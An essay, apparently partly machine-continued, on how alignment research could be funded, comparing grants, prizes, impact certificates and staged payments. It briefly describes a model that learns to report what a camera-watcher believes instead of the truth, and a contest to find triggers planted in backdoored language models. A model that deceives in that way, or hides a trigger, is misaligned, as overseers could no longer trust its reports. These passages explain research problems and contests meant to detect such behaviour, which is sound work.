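People who earned a share of every round's profit stayed in the business district about half the time and adjusted the old recipe. Those with a fixed wage explored more, but less systematically, and 55% of them kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those who would earn a share of later profits. The threat of early termination removed most of the benefit of delayed payment, and compensation restored about half of it.

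Delayed payment outperformed both the fixed wage and ordinary profit-sharing, and the statistical evidence for this was strong. The evidence for a difference between the fixed wage and ordinary profit-sharing was weaker, and the two groups' final profits did not differ significantly. The experiment is therefore better evidence for rewarding late success than for avoiding performance pay.

Participants in the experiment also gave up unusually little by exploring. A session lasted about an hour and everyone received $10 for attending, so nobody had to worry about living expenses during the ten unpaid rounds. The experimenters had also made sure that there was something better to find, which no alignment funder can do. Huang and colleagues registered a repeat of the experiment in *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* (Huang, 2025). They planned to recruit at least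 379 people in China and 144 in the United States, and the study was still under way in March 2026.

### Patient grants for working scientists

The best-known comparison of real scientists comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011). It compared investigators funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American foundation that supports individual biomedical researchers, with scientists on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. An NIH grant lasts three to five years, has more specific aims than the institute's funding and stops immediately if the agency does not renew it, according to MIT News. The institute supports people for longer and does not ask for preliminary results or expect early ones.

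The study covered 73 scientists whom the institute began to support between 1993 and 1995, and tracked their work until 2006. It compared them with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes and, separately, with 92 holders of an NIH award for highly promising projects. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to comparison scientists whose earlier records resembled those of the institute's investigators, then compared how each group's output changed.

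The institute's investigators published about 39% more papers than the early prize winners, and 96% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%. They also published about 35% more papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work. The number of these weaker papers rose no faster than the total, so the increase in highly cited papers is more striking, though many people cite the two increases together as evidence of risk-taking. The investigators also took up new keywords more often, which suggests that they changed direction more.

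The institute had chosen people it expected to do well, and matching on past records can't fully account for that judgement. In their review *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2025, revised January 2026), Franzoni and Veugelers note that the results could come from how the scientists were selected, the length of the support or the lack of pressure for early results.

The status of the appointment may also have raised citations. Grant reports in *The Scientist* that, in a later study of 424 of the institute's investigators, papers published just before their appointment received 12% more citations than expected. The appointment could not have improved work already in print. This effect might explain some of the extra highly cited papers, but probably not a near doubling.

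Neither funder paid for results, so the comparison can't show that advance grants work better than prizes. It suggests that longer grants to carefully chosen people produce more important work than shorter grants for specified projects.

### Universities that earn money for their research record

Several governments pay for research results by tying part of a university's funding to its recent record. In the UK, panels of experts grade a selection of each department's work every few years. The 2014 Research Excellence Framework increased the reward for work graded four stars, the top grade, and ended payments for work graded one or two stars.

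In *Performance-based research funding*, Banal-Estañol, Jofre-Bonet and colleagues (2023) studied how such funding affected economics and business research. They matched each British university to a weighted mixture of American universities with a similar publication record from 2001 to 2008, then compared the two from 2009 to 2014, when only the British university faced the stronger incentive.

British universities published more papers than their American counterparts, including more in top journals. But they also had more authors, and papers per author did not change, so the incentive apparently led universities to recruit people more than it made each researcher more productive. The gains in top journals went mainly to the Russell Group of research-intensive universities.

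Some economists had feared that research would shift towards business topics, because many thought the business panel was more generous. Overall, the share of papers in economics did not fall. But some universities switched from the economics panel to the business panel, and a smaller share of their economics papers then appeared in top journals than in the American comparison, without a matching improvement in their business research. This is modest evidence that researchers' priorities can follow payment rules even when the field as a whole hardly changes.

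Banal-Estañol and colleagues also review research on other countries. In Australia, funding based on publications was followed by more papers but perhaps fewer citations per paper. Italy's scheme may have helped most academics while slightly reducing the output of the best. Across 31 wealthy countries, publications rose only temporarily. A more positive review, *Performance-based research funding and its impacts on research performance* (Shin, Shim and colleagues, 2025), covered 33 articles on 11 countries and found generally good results, especially where expert panels also used metrics.

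These studies mostly count papers and citations, which are poor guides to exploration because a department could raise its counts by repeating a successful method. New Zealand may soon provide a better test of whether funding changes what researchers study. In September 2025 its government decided to replace its performance-based fund. According to *Positives and matters to consider for new Research Fund* (Freshwater, 2025), the new fund gives more priority to economic impact and to income from research that users request. Researchers could check whether work shifts away from subjects without paying users.

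### Caution among people who award grants

Advance grants can also discourage exploration if scientists expect to lose the next grant when a project fails. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined 103,164 periods of NIH funding between 1980 and 2015. It used four signs of risk: extreme successes or failures, work that displaced earlier research, a move away from the scientist's previous subject, and distance from what others in the field were doing.

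| Sign of risk | Fall in renewal rate, riskiest tenth against safest |
|---|---|
| Extreme successes or failures | 9.5 percentage points |
| Displacing earlier research | 11.1 points |
| Moving away from one's own previous work | 6.9 points |
| Standing apart from the field | 4.0 points |

When NIH renewed riskier grants, patents cited the resulting papers more often, which suggests that reviewers were too cautious about risk. Some caution may still be reasonable, since a risky project isn't necessarily promising. Novel projects, unlike risky ones, were more likely to win renewal, so reviewers did not simply dislike new ideas.

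Novelty did count against applicants at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder, according to a 2026 study by Feliciani and colleagues that Franzoni and Veugelers describe. Individual reviewers scored novel and conventional proposals about the same. But after the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same scores. The average success rate was 21.4%. This may be because a group that needs to agree settles on proposals that nobody dislikes.

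In a 2025 study of the European Research Council, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan found that young scientists who narrowly missed a grant but could reapply became less likely to produce very novel work. The council was set up to fund high-risk research, so a funder's stated wish for bold ideas is not enough to make applicants pursue them.

There is less evidence on the length of grants. Academics tend to do more novel work after they get permanent jobs, but Franzoni and Veugelers list long-term grants to individuals among the reforms that need proper evaluation. The study of 405 scientific awards found that prizewinning topics attracted more newcomers. This is evidence about how researchers choose topics, but it gives little indication of whether the newcomers then took more risks.

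An alignment funder who renews grants every year based on recent papers could therefore cause the same caution that critics expect from outcome payments. The second row of the payment table describes that funder quite well.

### Payment and interest in the work

Psychologists have studied the third danger since the 1970s. They often offer some people a reward for solving an interesting puzzle, then leave everyone alone and see who continues for fun. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 such studies. Rewards for finishing a task or doing it well reduced the time people later chose to spend on it by about a third of a standard deviation, which is a modest but not trivial effect.

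However, *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation* (Cameron and Pierce, 1994) had found that rewards did no general harm to intrinsic motivation, and only minimal harm when people expected a reward simply for taking part. Much of the later argument was about whether to include dull tasks, where people have little interest to lose. Alignment researchers usually choose their subject because it matters to them or fascinates them, so the results for interesting tasks seem more relevant. But a reward for a short puzzle session is very different from the income that lets somebody do research for years.

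Research on creativity is also divided. Ederer and Manso summarise psychological studies in which performance pay led people to repeat what had worked, but economists have found that it raises output in routine jobs such as fitting windscreens and planting trees. Eckartz, Kirchkamp and Schunk (2012), in *How Do Incentives Affect Creativity?*, asked people to make words from 12 letters and found no substantial difference between a flat fee, payment by output and a tournament. In the lemonade experiment, people with delayed performance pay explored more than people on a fixed wage, so the pay evidently did not destroy their willingness to try new things. Nobody tested whether they would have kept playing for fun.

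There is less evidence from real jobs. Banal-Estañol and colleagues found that British universities published more under stronger incentives, but did not measure how researchers felt about their work. Among health workers in results-based aid schemes, motivation rose in Zambia and fell in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the scheme had also cut their income. It therefore seems possible, but not inevitable, that paying for outcomes makes people lose interest in their work. An open prize that researchers can ignore is probably less likely to have this effect than a manager who ties each month's pay to a score.

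### What a prize for sparse autoencoders would have bought

A recent change of direction among interpretability researchers illustrates the danger. In 2023 and 2024, one of the most popular methods in the field was the sparse autoencoder, a network trained on another model's internal activity. It describes that activity using a few features at a time, chosen from many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise.

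It would also have been easy to write into a contract, because researchers had two measures of quality that a computer can calculate: how much of the model's performance remains when the autoencoder's description replaces the original activity, and how few features the description needs at once.

In March 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team had tested whether features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, a much simpler classifier trained directly on the model's activity, worked better. The team then gave SAEs a lower priority.

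Suppose that in mid-2024 a funder had promised £5 million for the first sparse autoencoder to preserve 95% of a certain model's performance with no more than 50 features active at once, and had set a deadline of the end of 2026. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning would have had an expected reward of £1 million. DeepMind's result would not have changed the rules, so the team would still have had the same incentive to continue. Its chances might even have improved as rivals gave up. A team on a flexible grant could have switched to other research without losing income.

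The prize would therefore have discouraged people from acting on new evidence. The funder would also have owed £5 million for a technical improvement that mattered much less than expected. The funder could have limited the loss by reserving a right to cancel the prize, but entrants would then have worried that it might cancel for a worse reason. In Manso's model, that kind of uncertainty makes exploration harder to encourage.

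The change of direction may turn out to be a mistake. DeepMind tested particular uses, such as detecting harmful requests, and classifiers for that purpose don't explain how a model works. Circuit tracing does try to explain that, and it relies on a method closely related to the sparse autoencoder. A prize could have kept some people working on an unfashionable method that might later prove useful. But the funder would have needed a reason to think it knew better than the researchers who were leaving.

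### A distant prize for an open goal

Advocates of outcome payments can answer much of this objection by proposing prizes that set a goal and leave the method open. In 2024 the funder could have asked for a way to detect harmful requests unlike any in the training data. A team could then have switched from sparse autoencoders to a probe and still won, though the result would have been less exciting.

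A prize with a distant deadline also tolerates early failure. DARPA repeated its desert race after nobody won the first one, so a team that failed badly could still win later. An NIH scientist with two bad years might not get a second chance. In the payment table, the two rules that reward late or repeated success give the strongest reasons to explore, and both are more like a distant prize than an annual grant.

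Whether this works depends on competition, which Manso's model leaves out. If the first team to succeed takes the whole reward, a team that spends a year on an untried method may lose to a rival using a familiar one. The incentive is then closer to payment for first-year success, which favours the known method. This problem disappears if known methods have almost no chance of reaching the goal. A sponsor who wants exploration should therefore set a target that seems out of reach of current methods, and accept that nobody may win.

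Entrants also need an income while they work towards the prize. Few researchers can afford five years without pay, which is much harder to bear than the ten unpaid rounds in the lemonade experiment. Even the charities in the Girls' Education Challenge became more cautious, though they had far less at stake. A distant prize is most likely to encourage exploration among people who already have secure jobs, wealthy backers or a grant.

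Some research also begins without a goal that a funder could announce. Many alignment researchers now study how a model behaves when it recognises that it is being tested. A prize committee in 2018 would probably not have thought to ask about this, however much it offered for safer models.

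## Mixed funding designs that alignment funders have tried

Paul Christiano, Vladimir Slepnev and Zvi Mowshowitz ran the AI Alignment Prize for four rounds from late 2017 to the end of 2018. They considered any new idea about alignment that the entrant had published online, so they did not have to predict which questions would be good ones to set. Since then, funders have tried prizes for narrower questions, a contest with a known answer, rewards for finished papers, tradable shares in future rewards, and early grants that a later round repays. Some of these schemes pay only for results, but they often operate alongside salaries and grants, so a researcher may receive both kinds of funding.

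### Contests with judges

The first round of the AI Alignment Prize drew more than 40 entries. The organisers had planned to award $5,000, but they liked the entries enough to award $15,000 to six winners. Scott Garrabrant won the top prize for classifying the ways a measure can fail once somebody tries to maximise it. He already worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment, and might well have written the piece without the prize.

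In the last round, the organisers received only 10 entries and gave $20,000 to four winners. They then closed the prize because participation had been falling. The money available per entry had risen more than fivefold, so a shortage of prize money is unlikely to explain the decline. Perhaps the first round collected ideas that people had already half worked out, and new ones took longer to develop than a round lasted.

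The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, offered a much narrower prize in early 2022 for ways of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. In ARC's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone. But if people trained it by rewarding answers that looked right to them, it may have learned to describe what someone watching through the camera would believe. Entrants had to propose a way of training the AI to give the true answer instead.

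ARC tested each proposal by looking for a counterexample, a conceivable way the training could still produce a model that misleads people. One good counterexample defeats a proposal, and other researchers can examine it, so this method depends less on the judges' taste than a general verdict on quality does. ARC offered prizes of up to $50,000. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. It also published the main approaches with counterexamples to them, so later researchers could see which ideas had failed and why.

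In the same year, AI Alignment Awards opened two contests to people with or without experience in AI safety. One was about corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The other was about goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. The organisers offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry, but expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000. The winners' announcement lists 118 submissions, five honourable mentions of $1,000 and seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. Thane Ruthenis, for example, won $11,000 for an essay on why a model in training might learn to pursue something that merely precedes and accompanies the intended goal.

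Based on the announced prize range, these awards total between $57,000 and $101,000, which allows a rough comparison of what the contests paid per entry.

| Contest | Entries | Awards | Total paid | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round | More than 40 | 6 | $15,000 | Under $375 |
| AI Alignment Prize, last round | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 197 | 56 | $274,000 | $1,390 |
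| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | 12 | $57,000–$101,000 | $480–$860 |

An average of $1,390 is reasonable pay for a few days' thought, but it would not support someone through a year of experiments. These contests were therefore suited to buying ideas and early arguments. A funder that wanted entrants to train and test models would have needed to offer much larger prizes or pay the entrants' costs upfront.

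Entrants to the AI Alignment Awards first submitted a 500-word summary, which about ten undergraduate and graduate students would judge before anyone else. A researcher who had worked extensively on corrigibility welcomed the attention to a neglected subject, but found it strange to expect progress from such short essays and such junior judges. Another critic worried that the contest might lead machine-learning researchers to conclude that alignment was a concern of rich people who knew little about the technology, or that the field looked down on universities and peer review.

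The organisers replied that they would often ask people with promising summaries for a longer entry, and that early feedback would save entrants from spending weeks on experiments or proofs for an idea with an obvious flaw. The corrigibility researcher said this made the contest look less weird and more useful. Student judges also leave senior researchers fewer entries to read. But students may be especially likely to reject an unfamiliar idea, and finding unfamiliar ideas is one of the main reasons to hold an open contest.

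### A contest with a known answer

The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 in a contest to find hidden triggers in language models. Such a model behaves normally until its input contains a particular word, phrase or pattern, and then does something its sponsor secretly trained it to do. The sponsor already knows the trigger, so checking an entry can be as simple as typing in the proposed trigger and watching the model. Outcome payments therefore suit this contest much better than an essay prize, because entrants can check their own work and don't have to guess what judges will like.

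The sponsor still has to choose the right level of difficulty. If the trigger is one word from a list of 50,000, an entrant can try them all in an afternoon, and the sponsor learns nothing about how to understand models. If the trigger is three such words in order, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and a computer that tries a million a second would need about four years to try them all. Anyone who finds that trigger in a month has probably learned something from the model's internal workings or its behaviour, which is what a funder of interpretability research would want.

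The sponsor must also decide what to do if an entrant finds a different input that produces the same behaviour. This might be a weakness in the model or a trick that avoids the intended problem. Publishing a rule beforehand would settle most disputes about this.

A method that finds planted triggers could fail on hidden tendencies that arose by accident during ordinary training. The people who plant a trigger know that it exists and what it does, while a company worried about deception doesn't know whether its model has a hidden tendency at all. A funder could reduce the risk of failure by hiding several kinds of behaviour in some models and nothing in others, then deducting money for false alarms.

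### Prizes for finished work beside grants

The Corrigibility Research Fund, which started in 2026, combines prizes with advance grants. Peter McCluskey, a long-standing donor to alignment work, provided the initial money, and Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, manages the fund as a volunteer. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, houses the fund and makes the final decisions. Harms planned to give away at least $200,000 in 2026, about half in prizes and half in grants. A small grant would get a project started, and a prize would reward it if the work turned out well.

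Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, reports giving $27,000 in July and $48,000 at the end of September. The two rounds went to about two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams, an average of a little over $3,000 per researcher. Harms hopes to give more than $60,000 in December. The fund had scheduled those awards for mid-December and had not announced them as of 5 December.

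Researchers don't have to apply for these prizes. Harms looks for good work on research forums and elsewhere, and asks people to send in anything that deserves attention. This saves researchers from writing proposals and the fund from reading them, but someone still has to follow the whole subject closely enough to notice good papers. Harms missed one of the most impressive papers on corrigibility when it came out in 2025. In it, Rubi Hudson proposed a way to change an AI's goals so that it accepts later corrections to them. Hudson has now received a $14,000 prize for the paper and a separate $20,000 grant for a new research group.

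Hudson's two awards illustrate how prizes and grants can work together. The paper existed before the fund began, so the prize could not have caused it. But the paper gave Harms good evidence of what Hudson could do, which made the grant less risky. The prize may also lead other researchers to expect rewards for similar papers.

That expectation is necessary for prizes to change what people work on. Harms wants future awards to be regular, predictable and large enough for researchers to aim for them, but can't guarantee that the fund will last. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the fund will still give prizes next year, and a 20% chance of winning $14,000 if it does. The expected reward is $1,400. The median applicant for one of the fund's grants asked for $25,000, so few people could choose a year's work because of such a prize.

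Harms also passed over several people who had made major contributions, including Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Wei Dai. With so little money, Harms preferred less established scientists who were clearly working on the subject. That is sensible, because a few thousand dollars would probably not change what Yudkowsky does next. But it means the awards depend on the recipient's circumstances as well as the value of the work. An investor who paid for a research project in return for a share of future prizes would find such awards hard to predict.

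### What a single judge can miss

Harms, the only judge of the corrigibility prizes, calls them more improvised than ideal, warns that they "represent only my single perspective", and asks readers not to take the exact sums too seriously. Conflict-of-interest rules prevent awards to Harms, Harms's family or current MIRI staff, but they don't guard against honest mistakes or a narrow view of the subject.

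The fund's grants provide some evidence of how much a second opinion can matter. Over 100 people applied by the August deadline, asking for around $2.5 million in total. Harms funded eight applications with grants of $1,500 to $35,000, totaling $132,000. Harms read and rated each application, then had Anthropic's Claude separately assess 93 of them using a written account of Harms's methods.

Harms and Claude gave the same initial rating to 73% of the applications. In about a fifth of cases, one thought the applicant was promising and the other did not. Harms looked at those applications again and switched to Claude's view on about two-thirds of them, or roughly one in eight of all applications.

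This doesn't prove that Claude was right, because Harms may have been too easily persuaded. Their agreement was also less impressive than it sounds, because Harms had initially rejected about three-quarters of the applicants, and a reader who rejected everyone would have agreed slightly more often than Claude did. Finished papers should also be easier to judge than plans. Still, if a second reader can change that many verdicts, one person's list of prizes probably includes some that a colleague would have given to somebody else.

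A single judge with published views is also easier to flatter. Harms has written at length about corrigibility, and suspected some applicants of using AI systems to add references to that work. In two cases, Claude took such references seriously, and Harms overruled Claude because the references seemed superficial. A prize that requires finished research makes such flattery harder, since applicants have to produce more than a proposal. But researchers may still choose problems and conclusions they expect the judge to like.

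The grants also aimed to attract people to alignment research, which a prize for a paper would do less well. Harms thought the most valuable effect of a $25,000 grant might be to draw in someone who would otherwise have worked on making AI more capable, which could matter far more than the funded project. Several of the eight grants went to newcomers, including a philosophy and mathematics student who received $3,000 and a palliative care physician who received $1,500 for a pilot study. They had little finished work for a prize to reward, and the fund accepted the risk that some of them might never produce anything important.

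### Impact certificates

An impact certificate lets an investor pay for a project now in return for a share of whatever a funder later pays for the result. Suppose a founder needs $4 to carry out a project. The founder and an investor agree that the whole certificate is worth $5, and the investor buys 80% of it for $4. The founder keeps the other 20% and does the work. A funder then looks at the finished project and decides how much to pay for the certificate.

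| What the funder pays for the whole certificate | Investor receives | Investor's gain or loss | Founder receives for the other 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $8 | +$4 | $2 |
| $5 | $4 | $0 | $1 |
| $0 | $0 | −$4 | $0 |

The founder has the $4 for costs in every row, so the founder doesn't have to pay for a failure, unlike someone who enters a prize contest without a backer. The certificate resembles a social impact bond, but the parties don't have to agree on a target or a price for success at the start. This makes it better suited to exploratory research, but it also means the investor has to guess what a future funder will value and whether that funder will still have money.

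Suppose a project has a 50% chance of being worth $10 and is otherwise worthless. A funder who pays the full value of successful projects will spend $5 on average for $5 of value, and gain nothing. An investor who paid $5 for the project's certificate can expect to break even. With an advance grant, the funder would pay $4 for the same average value and gain $1 on average. Certificates therefore need some other advantage to compete with grants.

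That advantage could come from investors choosing better projects. Suppose they can find projects with a 70% chance of success, and the funder promises to pay $8 for each result worth $10. The investor receives $6.40 of that after a success, or $4.48 on average, enough to justify investing $4. The funder spends $5.60 on average for $7 of value and gains $1.40, more than it gained from the grant. But if investors are no better than grantmakers at finding good projects, they would lose money on average at the same $8 price and stop investing.

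Harmful projects are a greater danger in alignment than in most charitable work. A project might have an even chance of producing $10 of benefit or $20 of damage, perhaps because it could help somebody build a more dangerous model. On average it would do $5 of harm. But a certificate can't be worth less than zero, so an investor would expect the same return as from a project with an even chance of producing $10 of benefit or nothing. A funder could refuse to reward a lucky success if the project was a bad bet when it began, but it would then have to judge the original plan as well as the result, which is much of the work of making advance grants.

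In 2023, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ran a small test of certificates with the team that created the funding platform Manifund, before using them for a larger grants programme. Alexander offered $20,000 for forecasting projects. Investors could fund projects on Manifund in the hope that Alexander would buy the certificates once the work was complete. In a second round in 2024, some projects that had applied for Alexander's ordinary grants sought investors instead.

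These rounds had two features that most certificate markets lack. A known buyer had promised to look at the finished projects, and investors could read years of the buyer's writing to work out what the buyer might value. Alignment funders can still learn only a little from these rounds. A forecasting project may produce a website or a tournament within a few months, and it is easy to see whether anyone used it, but an investor in a new theory of deception might wait many years for a less certain assessment.

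Another platform, Impact Markets, failed to find buyers after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founders had financed the Future Fund, one of the largest funders of work on catastrophic risks, which collapsed with the company. While that money was plentiful, people could reasonably expect a large funder to buy certificates for good work that grantmakers had missed. Afterwards, the remaining funders had more promising applicants than they could afford to support. Granting those applicants money could make new work possible, whereas buying certificates would reward investors for work already finished.

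By the same reasoning, certificates may have better prospects in late 2026. Donors who expect large sums but can't sell their shares before spring could promise to buy finished work later, and investors could cover the costs until then. But FTX's collapse shows that such promises are risky when they depend on one company's fortune. Investors would be safer if donors put the purchase money into a separate account before the work began.

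### Early grants that a later round repays

Lightcone Commons, Lightcone Infrastructure's funding platform launched in 2026, offers a simpler way to reward people who back good projects early. Funders can give chosen people, called direct grantors, a budget to spend without waiting for the next funding round (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). If the next round awards money to the same project, the first part of that award replaces what the grantor spent.

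If a grantor gives a project $10,000 in September, the first $10,000 awarded to the project in the next round goes back into the grantor's budget.

| Award in the next round | Repaid to the grantor's budget | Further money for the project | Shortfall in the grantor's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |

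The project keeps the original $10,000 whatever happens, so a researcher can start work without worrying about having to repay it. If the grantor chooses badly, the funder loses the money, and the grantor has less to give away next time but loses no personal savings. Habryka also encourages funders to increase the budgets of grantors whose choices later look highly effective, and to refund part of the money when a project narrowly misses an award.

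Over several rounds, a small difference in judgement can have a large effect on how much a grantor is able to give. Suppose two grantors each start with $100,000 and spend their whole budget between rounds. One gets back 70% of what it spent each time, and the other gets back 90%. If this continues, the first will make about $333,000 of grants in total and the second about $1 million. The scheme therefore lets grantors who are good at predicting the later awards distribute more money, and no researcher has to work for a deferred payment.

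But the later award is a weak test of whether a project achieved anything. Lightcone Commons plans a funding round every three months, so its evaluators will often see only a few weeks of work and may mostly be judging the same plan that the grantor judged. A grantor who wants repayment also has a reason to choose projects that the evaluators already like and avoid unusual ones that may take five years to prove their worth. Funders could counter this by waiting longer to decide whose budgets to increase.

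According to Lightcone Commons, funders have very few reliable proxies for the quality of a grant, and even fewer that are hard to game. Its main solution is to recruit evaluators with strong track records, let them debate one another, and show their reasoning to funders. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them. Their pay depends on gaining funders' trust rather than on how the grants turn out, although a disappointed funder can follow someone else in the next round.

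Habryka expected funders to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round. The tentative contributions included $10 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on condition that other funders matched it, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Applications closed on 23 August. By the middle of November, Lightcone Commons had decided which grants to make and published a report on the round. Habryka had planned only limited use of direct grants in that round, so it did little to test the repayment rule.

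### Speculation grants at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn mainly finances, has a longer history with early grants. Its speculation grantors can give applicants money before the main round. These grants also serve as a filter, since a project has generally needed one before the fund's recommenders would consider it on equal terms with other applicants. A recommender can now bring a project without one back into consideration, but must then evaluate it. Habryka still thinks it would be misleading to tell applicants that a speculation grant is meaningfully optional.

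Recommenders still have a heavy workload despite the filter. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026) describes the experience of Mowshowitz, who organised the 2018 prize and has been a recommender for the fund four times. In the 2026 round, more than 200 applications remained after the fund had removed those without an initial endorsement. The fund expects a recommender to work for about 30 hours, which would allow an average of about nine minutes per application if the recommender did nothing else. Mowshowitz regularly spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times as much, but still felt short of time and thought the process was "clearly breaking down".

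Lightcone Commons has therefore dropped the requirement for an early speculation grant. Its staff give every application an initial rating, and evaluators can ignore subjects they don't know well, which thezvi expects to make the work more manageable. The change also separates quick funding from access to the recommenders. In the older fund, a speculation grant provides both, which gives a few early grantors considerable power over which projects the recommenders see. The older system has the advantage that an unusual project may need only one enthusiastic supporter, but the project still has to find that person in time.

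In both systems, the money arrives early and someone else later decides what happens next, so neither pays the researcher for a result. This helps with the shortage of grantmakers, because funders can give new people small budgets and increase them gradually. The systems are much less useful for determining whether a £5 million prize would produce better research than a £5 million grant.

### Money released in stages

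Some funders approve a project at the start but release its money in stages. One programme at the UK AI Security Institute pays researchers after they show that they have met each agreed milestone. This protects the institute from paying for work that never happens.

Paying only after each milestone can also exclude capable people who have no savings. Suppose a project costs £50,000 a quarter, with a milestone at the end of each quarter, and the institute takes another month to check the work and pay. The team will have spent about £67,000 before the first payment arrives. A large university can cover that easily, but a two-person nonprofit may need a loan or a second funder. An advance for the first four months would solve the problem while keeping later payments conditional.

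The choice of milestone determines whether staged payment makes researchers cautious. If a milestone required a team to run an experiment and publish the result, whatever it showed, the team could report that its method had failed without losing the payment. A milestone that required the method to beat an existing one would give the team a reason to choose an easy comparison or hide an awkward result. Most completed experiments are outputs rather than outcomes, but outputs may be the better thing to pay for in exploratory work.

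Milestones can also become outdated. A team that promised in January to test a method on one model might learn more by switching to a newer model in June. The programme manager needs authority to change the milestone quickly, or the team will face the same slow approvals as the charities in the Girls' Education Challenge.

Coefficient Giving staged its $160 million grant to Resolution differently. About a third of the money, $52 million, depends on how many people Resolution hires and how much computing it needs, not on what its researchers find. Resolution can therefore publish a disappointing result without putting that money at risk, and Coefficient Giving avoids setting aside money that Resolution may not be able to use.

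This arrangement limits waste, but it does not reward success. An organisation could hire quickly, use all its computing time and learn nothing of value. Coefficient Giving therefore has to rely on its initial judgement of the people and on what it later learns about their work. The Apollo Research member's plan to automate safety work would impose a much stricter test, because everything after the first $5 million would depend on a rising safety score. The funder would risk only 4% of the total before the first results, but whether the rest was well spent would depend on how well the score measured safety.

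The looser condition used for Resolution seems more sensible for an organisation doing several kinds of exploratory research. Its staff may find that the most important question is one they had not planned to study, and a fixed score would discourage them from pursuing it. The stricter version makes more sense for a programme in which coding agents repeatedly try to improve one well-tested detector, because a stalled score would be a good reason to stop buying computing time.

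The table compares who decides and who can lose money under each arrangement. A project can fail under any of them, even those that pay the researcher in full.

| Design | What triggers payment | Who judges | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | A new published idea that the judges rank highly | The organisers | Entrants |
| Prize for eliciting latent knowledge | A proposal that makes progress on ARC's problem | ARC | Entrants |
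| AI Alignment Awards | A short entry, usually followed by a longer one, that the judges admire | Students at first, then the final judges | Entrants |
| Jane Street and Dwarkesh Patel contest | Finding a hidden trigger | The sponsor, using a known answer | Entrants |
| Corrigibility prizes | Finished work that the manager admires | Harms, subject to Lightcone's approval | Researchers, unless a grant or salary covers the work |
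| Corrigibility grants | Approval of a person and a plan | Harms, subject to Lightcone's approval | The fund |
| Impact certificate | A funder's decision to buy the finished work | The buyer | The investor, and the founder for the share kept |
| Early grant through Lightcone Commons | The grantor's approval; a later award repays the grantor's budget | The grantor, then the next round's evaluators and funders | The funder behind the grantor's budget |
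| Speculation grant | An early grantor's approval | The speculation grantor | The fund |
| UK AI Security Institute milestones | Completion of an agreed step | The institute | The research team until it is paid |
| Resolution's conditional $52 million | Hiring and computing needs | Coefficient Giving | Coefficient Giving |
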